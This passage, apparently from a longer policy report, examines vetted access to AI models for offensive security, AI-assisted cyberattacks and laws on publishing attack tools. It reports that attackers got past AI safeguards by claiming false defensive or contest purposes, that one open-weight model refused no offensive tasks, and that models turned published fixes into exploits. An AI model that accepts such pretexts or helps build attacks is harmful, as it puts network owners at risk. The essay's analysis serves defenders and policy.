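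Anthropic also comes closer than Fortra to checking whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. Its basic approval covers only the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, except for independent bug hunting under a bug bounty programme's rules. If an approved bank's account starts probing a hospital, Anthropic has good reason to question the activity. It could in principle notice this from the requests, but it has not published how often it looks or what it compares.

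Testers give up some privacy in return. The provider may hold records of a client's unfixed weaknesses, which would be useful to an intruder. A red team that works on isolated systems cannot send requests to an outside provider.

### What providers have caught

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called an AI-led espionage campaign. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Over ten days the company closed the accounts it identified and notified victims and the authorities.

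Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* called this a much more sophisticated use of AI than the malware Google had just reported, which queried a language model while it ran. The case is the best public evidence for monitoring how a model is used. Anthropic could reconstruct the operation from its own records, whereas investigators of the attack on Ireland's health service had to work from the victim's machines. But Anthropic noticed only after the operation had begun, and some of the break-ins had succeeded. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description because nobody else held the records.

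A year later Google described an attack that ran without human involvement at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system monitored widely used software for security fixes, worked out which flaw each fix repaired, then wrote and launched an attack on machines that had not installed the fix. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google did not name a group or a state.

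That system used both frontier models, the most capable ones available, and models the attackers ran themselves. By closing the group's accounts, a provider would therefore have weakened the operation, possibly a great deal, but not ended it. Google's evidence, as Otto describes it, came from the attackers' code and server. This suggests that investigators will still need the older methods even if every AI company monitors its users well.

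Otto also gives figures that suggest AI is speeding up attacks, though they are hard to interpret. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the vendor knew of them), up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. Better detection could explain part of the increase, and the count does not separate flaws found by AI from the rest. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a common programming language for websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

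Google has also shut down accounts. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminal AI services that were sold as independent but ran on commercial models. A provider that finds such a seller can cut off all the seller's customers by closing a few accounts, unless the seller has a replacement ready. No one has published a count of offenders who returned under other names, and providers can't count misuse they failed to notice. The evidence that closing accounts works is therefore weaker than the evidence for the Morpheus takedowns, where the police at least checked how many addresses were offline at the end of the week.

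### False purposes and borrowed accounts

A criminal risks nothing by giving a false explanation if nobody checks it. The group that used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. State-backed users of Google's Gemini pretended to be students in hacking competitions, where contestants break into systems built for the purpose, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. Both stories were plausible because thousands of honest people make the same requests.

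Vetting makes it harder to pose as a legitimate user. An applicant now needs a real identity or a registered business, and for offensive work also a record of past testing. A gang could still pay a genuine firm to apply, as Conti did to get the security software Carbon Black, but the model's provider can keep monitoring the account after approving it.

The hardest case would be a real testing firm that also works for criminals. Its account would show a new target every few weeks, as an honest firm's would. The provider could ask to see the contract for a particular target and confirm it with the client. Checking every contract would be slow and would reveal which companies had hired testers, so spot checks seem more realistic.

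Attackers can also skip the application and take over a legitimate customer's account. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who used an exposed access credential to get into a company's cloud environment, turned on AI services there and sought more computing power to run them. To the provider, this would have looked like an established customer expanding its use of AI. Google disabled accounts and other assets connected with several such campaigns and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

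This explains why the vetted programmes control logins so closely. Anthropic allows users of its defensive tier to connect software with access keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. Anyone who copies such a key can use it. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. These precautions make theft harder, and a provider can disable a stolen login as soon as it learns of the theft.

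Stealing the model itself would be far worse. A stolen model would be the closest equivalent to a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, because someone with its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it on private hardware without refusals, logs or an account that the provider could close.

### The burden on small security firms

An established testing company can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a single proof, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. A consultant who works alone and has none of the standard proofs cannot meet the two-tester requirement, and people who apply as individuals can get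 only the defensive tier.

Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. The firm then needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about one week. Most of the firm's work is testing other people's networks, so the first approval is of limited use until the second arrives. Even then, the firm may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

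OpenAI's rules are hard on small operators in other ways. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red. Organisations may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but they may not extend their access to customers. OpenAI directs firms that want to do that to a separate partner programme. Daybreak is not available in every region. The contract also makes customers pay third-party claims that arise from a breach of its terms, without the usual cap on liability, a risk that a large consultancy can insure against more easily than a firm of three people.

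Some applicants face refusal for reasons they cannot change. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that it could be compelled to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a competent tester may have no way to qualify because of the country they work in.

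How much this matters depends on what rejected firms do next. They can keep using the ordinary models, which refuse some of their work, or switch to a model that anyone can download. If many switch, the provider will no longer see how these honest users work, and it won't have stopped criminals, who can switch too.

### Models outside anyone's control

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A company that rents out such a model can still monitor its customers, but those customers can get the same model from another company or run it themselves.

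Delaying release is about the only control the developer of an open-weight model has, because after publication it cannot refuse a request or close an account. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its model GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

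The models themselves do not necessarily refuse to help with attacks either. The earlier GLM-5.2 declined none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Three groups have assessed how far these models trail closed ones. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used an index of cybersecurity scores compiled by their research group, Epoch AI. On 16 October they reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on the index, matched the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six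 to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, did not estimate the gap in months but found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

The estimates roughly agree, and all put the gap higher than Z.ai's CyberGym result would suggest. A model can score unusually well on a single benchmark that suits it. The gap in cybersecurity also seems wider than the general one, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts at an average of four months for the first part of 2026. It isn't clear that the cyber gap is still closing, because Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's.

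In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this progress had made the dispute over who should get Anthropic's most capable model irrelevant. The average lag of six to seven months gives his argument some support. Mythos Preview came out in April, so an open-weight model of similar ability would be expected in October or November, however carefully Anthropic chose its 40 organisations. Any particular model could still arrive sooner or later than the average.

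But "moot" is too strong, because attackers were still using hosted frontier models in Google's November case, although they could also run their own. They presumably found the hosted models better or easier to use, and as long as they do, providers can catch some of them. Vetted defenders can also renew their lead by moving to each new closed model while everyone else waits for an open equivalent. Restricting access therefore gives defenders a head start, but its value depends on what they do with the time.

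### What six or seven months are worth

Defenders can use the head start to find flaws before attackers have a model that could find them. This protects people only if somebody checks each flaw, writes a fix and publishes it, and users install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than these later steps.

The most detailed figures come from Glasswing, Anthropic's project to give Mythos to selected organisations. By May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 possible issues, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged over 90% of them to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Two months into the project, checking the results already took longer than producing them.

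Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what happened to the flaws it reported. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 software projects. By November, Infosecurity Magazine wrote, 217 were marked as fixed and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Maintainers had therefore marked only about 4% of the total as fixed.

Glasswing had been running for about seven months by then, so maintainers had averaged 31 fixes a month. At that rate, they would fix about 200 more flaws in the next six and a half months, again about 4% of the backlog. An attacker who got an equally capable open-weight model then would find nearly all of the flaws still there.

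This calculation is probably too gloomy. Maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and fixes usually come some time after a report, so the rate could rise. Some of the 4,866 are probably also duplicates or mistakes. VulnCheck found more withdrawn and duplicate entries in the ledger than fixed ones, and doubted Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 91.4%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability. But a volunteer still has to read each false report, which leaves less time for repairs.

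Large companies have made better use of the head start. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large companies employ engineers who know the code, while many of the open-source projects they depend on have only a few volunteers.

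Giving more people access to a powerful model would therefore do little for open-source software unless they also wrote and tested repairs instead of only sending in more reports. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. That equals about $7,200 for each of the 4,866 outstanding reports, though the company did not reserve the money for them.

The usual rules of disclosure also create time pressure. Researchers generally keep a flaw secret for 90 days so that maintainers can repair it. In its first review of the ledger, VulnCheck noted that 168 findings would reach that deadline within a month. If Anthropic publishes an unrepaired flaw, attackers learn of it without a model of their own, but if it waits, users do not know they are exposed.

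Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in the code before users receive the update. Anyone can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw while users are still exposed to it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned public fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have had to click only once.

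The attackers described in Google's November report were already doing something similar against websites. A six-month head start does not help here, because the attacker only needs a model good enough to read the fix, not an advanced one that can discover the flaw. Software makers can protect users by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, and organisations can do so by installing them the same day.

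## What the law can ask of people who make and publish attack tools

A model provider can close an account and Fortra can refuse a licence, but neither can stop a programmer from putting an AI attack framework online for free. Criminal law could in principle prohibit this, but legislators tried to avoid criminalising honest testers when they wrote the existing laws on attack tools, so most of these laws also don't cover someone who publishes a tool for free.

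Applying each law to the same three cases shows how the laws differ. In the first, a company sells an attack tool under licence to customers it has checked, as Fortra does. In the second, someone sells cracked copies of the tool on a hacking forum. In the third, someone publishes an AI attack framework free of charge for authorised testing, and attackers start using it within weeks.

### When supplying a tool is a crime

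Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, obliges members to punish people who make, sell, distribute or put online a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime. According to the Council of Europe's official explanation, the drafters rejected a rule limited to tools made exclusively for crime because they thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected a rule that covered every tool and depended only on the defendant's intent. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools.

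A prosecutor must also prove specific intent for the program to be used in a crime, and Article 6 exempts tools made for authorised testing. The treaty binds only states, and its members have put it into national law in different ways.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose "purpose" is to commit one. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, according to lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*. Soon after the section came into force in 2007, the manager of a penetration-testing firm, a computer-science professor and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) that it threatened their ordinary activities. The court declined to take up the complaints in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) because the section did not apply to what the three were doing.

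The court held that a program falls under section 202c only if somebody developed or modified it to commit computer crimes. That intention must also be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. A program does not qualify just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime.

The professor's situation was close to that of someone who publishes an AI attack framework. He put security tools for his students on his website, where strangers could also download them, and he had heard that some students used them illegally. The court did not need to decide whether he had accepted this misuse, because he had given no sign that the tools had a criminal purpose.

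The testing firm also collected real malware from dubious forums, and this malware could meet the definition. The firm was legally safe because its clients had agreed to the tests. But the court warned that anyone who posts such malware openly on the internet may well have the necessary intent, because they cannot know who will get it. Open publication can therefore be incriminating in Germany if the program is malware rather than a dual-use tool.

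British law could reach the professor more easily. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for computer crime, whatever its author designed it for. The maximum penalty is again two years. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, notes that the Act does not define "likely" and tells prosecutors to look at what the program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. For example, it distinguishes sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals from posting it openly.

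While Parliament was considering the law, the Home Office suggested that "likely" meant a 50% chance, according to *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge University. For software that thousands of people copy, the result still depends on whether the test applies to each copy or to the tool as a whole. Suppose 2% of the people who download a free tool are criminals. Any one copy is then very unlikely to be used in a crime, so almost every author of a free tool is safe if the test applies to each copy. But the chance that at least one of *n* copies will be used in a crime is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at 35 downloads and reaches 87% at 100. Almost no author of a free tool is therefore safe if the test applies to the tool as a whole.

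The CPS also asks whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes, has a substantial installed base, and is sold through legitimate channels. An established product like Cobalt Strike meets these criteria more easily than a framework that came out last month, even if the two do much the same thing.

An author's belief about who will use a tool can change. Someone who publishes a framework in July may honestly expect only testers to use it, but would find that harder to claim in November, after the FBI has described the attacks. The prosecution must prove belief, not just suspicion. A person who reposted ARTEX in Britain after the FBI's alert would face much greater legal risk than its original author did at release.

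ThreatBook, the owner of CyberStrikeAI, is subject to Chinese criminal law. That law punishes people who supply programs made specially for breaking into computers, or who supply any program to someone they know is using it for a break-in. The second provision would be hard to apply to a publisher who never learns who downloaded the code.

### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, not including China, to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that evades or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how the machine runs. The controls apply to the systems that create, deliver or command such software but not to the software itself, so in Cobalt Strike's case they are aimed at the team server rather than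 Beacon.

The United States proposed its own version in 2015. Security companies and researchers objected that they would need licences for ordinary work, such as telling a foreign colleague about a flaw. The Wassenaar members then exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and the US government published a narrower rule in October 2021.

Under that rule, an American company can export these tools to most countries without an individual licence. It needs one for many government customers in countries of concern, and for any recipient that it knows, or has reason to know, will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. A test based on the recipient's intended use is closer to what matters than one based on the tool's design, though the exporter still has to apply it before any attack takes place. Cobalt Strike itself is in an encryption category, which generally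 takes precedence when a product contains controlled encryption.

American export controls mostly exempt software that anyone can obtain without restriction. Oddly, this means an author has to check the export rules before sending an attack framework only to selected foreign testers, but generally not before posting it publicly, where criminals can get it too.

### The Pall Mall Process

France and the United Kingdom started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The term covers spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire (Panagiotopoulos, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse*, 2026). The Pall Mall Process (2025) produced a voluntary, non-binding code of practice for states, which 27 countries had signed by July 2026.

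The UK government then announced a private consultation with industry on good practice, and techUK's *Offensive cyber industry invited to share views* (2025) asked vulnerability researchers and exploit writers to take part. The guidelines are meant to define responsible behaviour for individual developers as well as companies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools*.

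A voluntary code attracts firms that already behave well. The Record reported criticism that participants such as NCC Group and Thales do not sell the services that cause concern. The word "commercial" is another obstacle, because some frameworks are free. An analysis in Lawfare recommends extending the process to non-commercial tools and to those that states develop themselves. Even then, an anonymous programmer would have little reason to comply, though a company like ThreatBook might comply if governments refused to buy from firms that ignored the guidelines.

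### How the rules treat each person

| Rule | Licensed seller | Seller of cracked copies | Author of a free AI attack framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Not covered | Doubtful, because cracking alters the licence check and not the program's main purpose | Usually not covered |
| UK, section 3A | Lawful, unless the seller believes a buyer is likely to commit a crime | Covered if the seller believes the buyers are criminals | Depends on what the author believes about the users |
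| Germany, section 202c | Not covered | Possible if someone altered the copy for criminals, doubtful for a mere reseller | Usually not covered, even if the author knows of some misuse |
| Wassenaar controls and the US rule | Must check foreign buyers | Covered, but will ignore the rules | Mostly exempt if anyone can download it |
| Pall Mall Process | Within the planned guidelines | Will ignore them | Outside, unless the process drops the word "commercial" |

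The seller of cracked copies is the clearest offender of the three, but laws about a tool's purpose fit the case poorly because Cobalt Strike is still a testing tool after somebody removes the licence check. Prosecutors would probably do better with copyright law, which the civil plaintiffs used in 2023, or with a charge of helping a particular gang. Section 3A avoids this problem because it depends on what the seller believes about the buyers. An advertisement on a ransomware forum would be good evidence of that belief.

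Only the British rule puts someone who publishes an attack tool for free at serious legal risk, and even there the outcome depends on a word the law doesn't define. Whether other countries should go further is part of an older dispute among security professionals over whether attack tools should be published at all.

### The case for publishing

Free tools let organisations with little money test their defences. A school or small hospital is unlikely to get a three-month exercise like CISA's, but it might have an administrator who can run a free framework over a weekend and fix what it finds. Restricting such tools to vetted companies would make testing hardest for the organisations with the weakest defences.

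Openness also helps people learn. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German Informatics Society (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), argues that the ban on hacking tools keeps researchers from learning to use them without breaking the law. The Constitutional Court's 2009 ruling protects more of this work than the white paper suggests, but students may well choose another subject if they have to read the ruling before an exercise.

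Defenders can study published code as well, and its users are easier to find when they leave a shared default, such as ARTEX's icon, unchanged. Scanners would have much less to look for if a gang wrote its own private tool.

The most persuasive argument for openness is that criminals use prohibited tools anyway, so a ban mainly stops well-meaning researchers. Petersen and colleagues make this argument, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had earlier told the Constitutional Court that criminals could get malware from foreign sources. The argument is strongest when attackers already have an equally good tool, and weaker when a new tool would give them an ability they lack.

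### The case against

Critics reply that publishers do criminals' development work for free. The best-known study supports them. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for 129 open-source attack tools in malware samples and reports of attacks. He found that criminals and state-backed groups of every level used the tools widely. But they seldom adopted tools that took expertise to operate, even when these were technically better.

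That finding makes AI attack frameworks look more worrying than earlier free tools. Users describe a goal in ordinary language, so the difficulty that once deterred weak attackers has largely gone. Italy's national response team, quoted by The Hacker News, said agents let even attackers "with little structure" reach a scale and effectiveness that once depended on skilled people. The Swiss cybersecurity centre said the number of AI agents reachable on the internet had almost doubled since October 2026, although that count does not separate attackers from testers.

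When a researcher publishes a flaw, the software's maker can repair it, and the information becomes less dangerous. There is no equivalent repair for an attack framework, because these frameworks mostly exploit known weaknesses. Each potential victim has to fix its own network, and many were already behind, while attackers can use the framework the day it comes out.

Sliver complicates both arguments. It was free, yet criminals largely ignored it at first, so making a tool free does not guarantee that they will use it. But a free tool gives them a ready replacement when they want one, which weakens any campaign against the tool they use now.

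Litvak's study and the Sliver figures measure how many attackers use public tools, not how many attacks would have failed without them. Conti had programmers who could have written their own tools, but small gangs probably did not. Publishing attack tools therefore most likely adds more to the number of capable attackers than to the abilities of the best ones.

### Why people still share ARTEX

Cox (2026) asked people still distributing ARTEX why they did so and what they thought of requests to take it down. His title, *I'm not going to remove the repository*, quotes a refusal, and the headline of his main report quotes the reason, "the code is already copied everywhere".

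Deleting one of thousands of forks would hardly matter to an attacker, so one person who shares a fork can reasonably claim to have little influence. But everyone who shares a fork could say the same, which does not show that the copies are harmless together. A copy with a clear English description and recent fixes also attracts more users than an abandoned one. Under British law it is no defence that others supply the same program.

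### Compromises on publication

Some proposals would let authors publish attack tools but limit when, how or to whom. One is delayed release, in which the author gives the tool to defenders first. Delaying the disclosure of a software flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it, but a framework that uses known techniques leaves no single maker with a flaw to fix. A delay would therefore help only if security companies used the time to learn to detect the tool. Delayed release makes more sense for a framework that includes attacks on unpatched flaws.

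Authors could also publish detection rules with their tools. Litvak suggested that they make their code easy to recognise, for example by including unusual values that security products can look for. This would hinder honest testers little and would catch careless attackers, though other attackers could remove the markers. ARTEX puts no program of its own on the victim's machine, so defenders would also need rules that detect its behaviour.

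Under the British guidance, supplying a tool only to vetted users counts in the supplier's favour. Fortra has staff to check users, but a volunteer does not, and one approved user who reposts the code can defeat the vetting. A professional association could check users for many small projects. Governments that want authors to vet their users should also clarify the export rules, which currently favour publishing tools openly.

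### Six options for AI attack frameworks

| Option | Who could enforce it | What would remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on code hosts | A regulator that can fine the host | Hosts abroad and copies that people pass on privately |
| Identity checks before download | Code hosts and vendors | Copies reposted by someone who passed the check |
| Proof of authorisation before a scan | Vendors of hosted testing services | Open-source versions with the check removed |
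| Logging | Vendors, clients and courts | Operators who delete their logs or never keep any |
| Liability for negligent release | Victims, in civil courts | Authors who are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay |
| Legal protection for good-faith testers | Prosecutors and courts | Charges in other countries, and criminals, whom it does not restrain |

None of these duties would stop a criminal who already has the code. A duty on code hosts could do the most to slow the spread of a new framework, because most people look for software on a few large sites. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has explicitly allowed dual-use security tools since 2021, but it reserves the right to restrict code that directly supports an active attack. A law could require hosts to suspend a framework and its forks when a national cybersecurity agency shows that attackers are using it.

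Acting quickly would matter more than acting severely. ARTEX was still rare in August, so a suspension then would have left far fewer people with a copy to repost. But an agency would have had to recognise the danger from little evidence, and an agency that acts on little evidence will sometimes suspend a harmless project. Any suspension should therefore expire after a few weeks unless a court renews it, and the author should be able to appeal.

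Legislators would also have to define what hosts must remove. EU law already exposes a host to liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content online, but a dual-use framework is not illegal under a test like Germany's. A definition based on what a program can do would include long-established testing tools, while one based on documented attacks would be narrower but would cover a program only after attackers had used it.

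Identity checks work best when the user has to keep coming back, as with the vetted access that AI companies now offer. When code runs on the user's own server, the publisher checks identity only once, at download. That check might still discourage casual misuse and give police a list of early users, but it would burden people with good reasons for anonymity, including researchers in countries that prosecute them.

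The law could require proof of authorisation, because authorisation is the difference between a test and a crime. A hosted service could ask the customer to place a code on the target's website, as search engines do to confirm who runs a site, and refuse to scan any site without the code. This would also have helped Joensen, whose copy of ARTEX considered companies outside the agreed scope. In an open-source framework, anyone who can edit the program can delete the check, so it would mainly protect honest users from their own mistakes.

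Even honest users would struggle to get every permission, because a car or a hospital device contains components from many manufacturers. Petersen and colleagues say that obtaining consent from all of them takes disproportionate effort. They cite a researcher who asked manufacturers for permission to test their products. Of those he asked, only 15% replied, and about 13% agreed without restrictive conditions. A strict rule should therefore accept consent from whoever operates the system, at least for tests that do not touch other people's machines.

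Logging takes little effort and helps a tester who later has to explain what happened. The BVerfG advised the testing firm to reduce its legal risk by thoroughly documenting its procedures and its clients' approval. But CyberStrikeAI was already advertised with an "auditable workspace" that kept evidence and could replay a run, and attackers used the tool anyway. The log is stored on the operator's own server, so somebody else would have to hold a copy for it to help investigators, and that copy would list the weaknesses of every client.

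Liability for negligent release would let victims sue a publisher who took no reasonable precautions. The threat of a lawsuit could influence a company with assets, such as a security firm that gives away a framework to advertise its services, more than an anonymous volunteer with less to lose. Victims would also have to show that the attack would not have happened without that particular tool, and that the publisher should be held responsible for a stranger's crime. American publishers could argue that computer code is protected speech, which some courts have accepted.

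Product-liability law offers victims little help. The EU's revised rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, include software but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They also cover only defective products, and an attack framework harms its victims when it works as designed. A negligence rule broad enough to cover volunteers would probably deter honest ones from publishing their tools sooner than it stopped criminals from copying them.

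### Protecting testers who act in good faith

Stricter rules on tools would do less harm if honest testers had firmer legal protection. Ethical hacking is explicitly legal in seven European countries, according to Petersen and colleagues, and two more drop the prosecution under certain conditions. Poland exempts people who act solely to secure a system. A Portuguese decree of December 2025 requires testers to have good intentions and no financial motive, cause no damage and report promptly. Belgium requires them to report promptly to its cybersecurity centre and do no more than is necessary and proportionate.

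A German case shows why testers want this in law. The courts convicted an IT expert who had found a serious flaw in a company's online-shopping software. A court in Aachen treated the passwords he discovered as special protection, even though they were unencrypted. In 2024 the German justice ministry drafted a bill to separate security research from punishable conduct (BMJ, 2024). Kipker noted in *The new cybercriminal law* that the bill would have left section 202c, the offence covering tools, unchanged.

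The present coalition has also promised legal certainty for researchers. After workshops in May and June 2026, Petersen and colleagues proposed that prosecutors be required to prove intent to cause harm. They would amend or abolish section 202c so that the law punishes the illegal use of a tool and not its production. Publishing an AI attack framework in Germany would then be lawful, and only the attackers would be liable.

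In Britain, the CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* proposes a legal defence for unauthorised access when the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms. It calls the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance much vaguer than its American counterpart.

These proposals are mostly written for a person who examines one system and reports what they find. An AI attack framework lets the same well-meaning person probe thousands of organisations in a night without permission from any of them. Every defender who noticed would have to treat the probe as a real attack, and an agent could damage a fragile system before the agent's user knew the system existed. Belgium's proportionality requirement handles this better than a test of intent alone, because a court can accept that the tester meant well and still find that scanning thousands of organisations was disproportionate.
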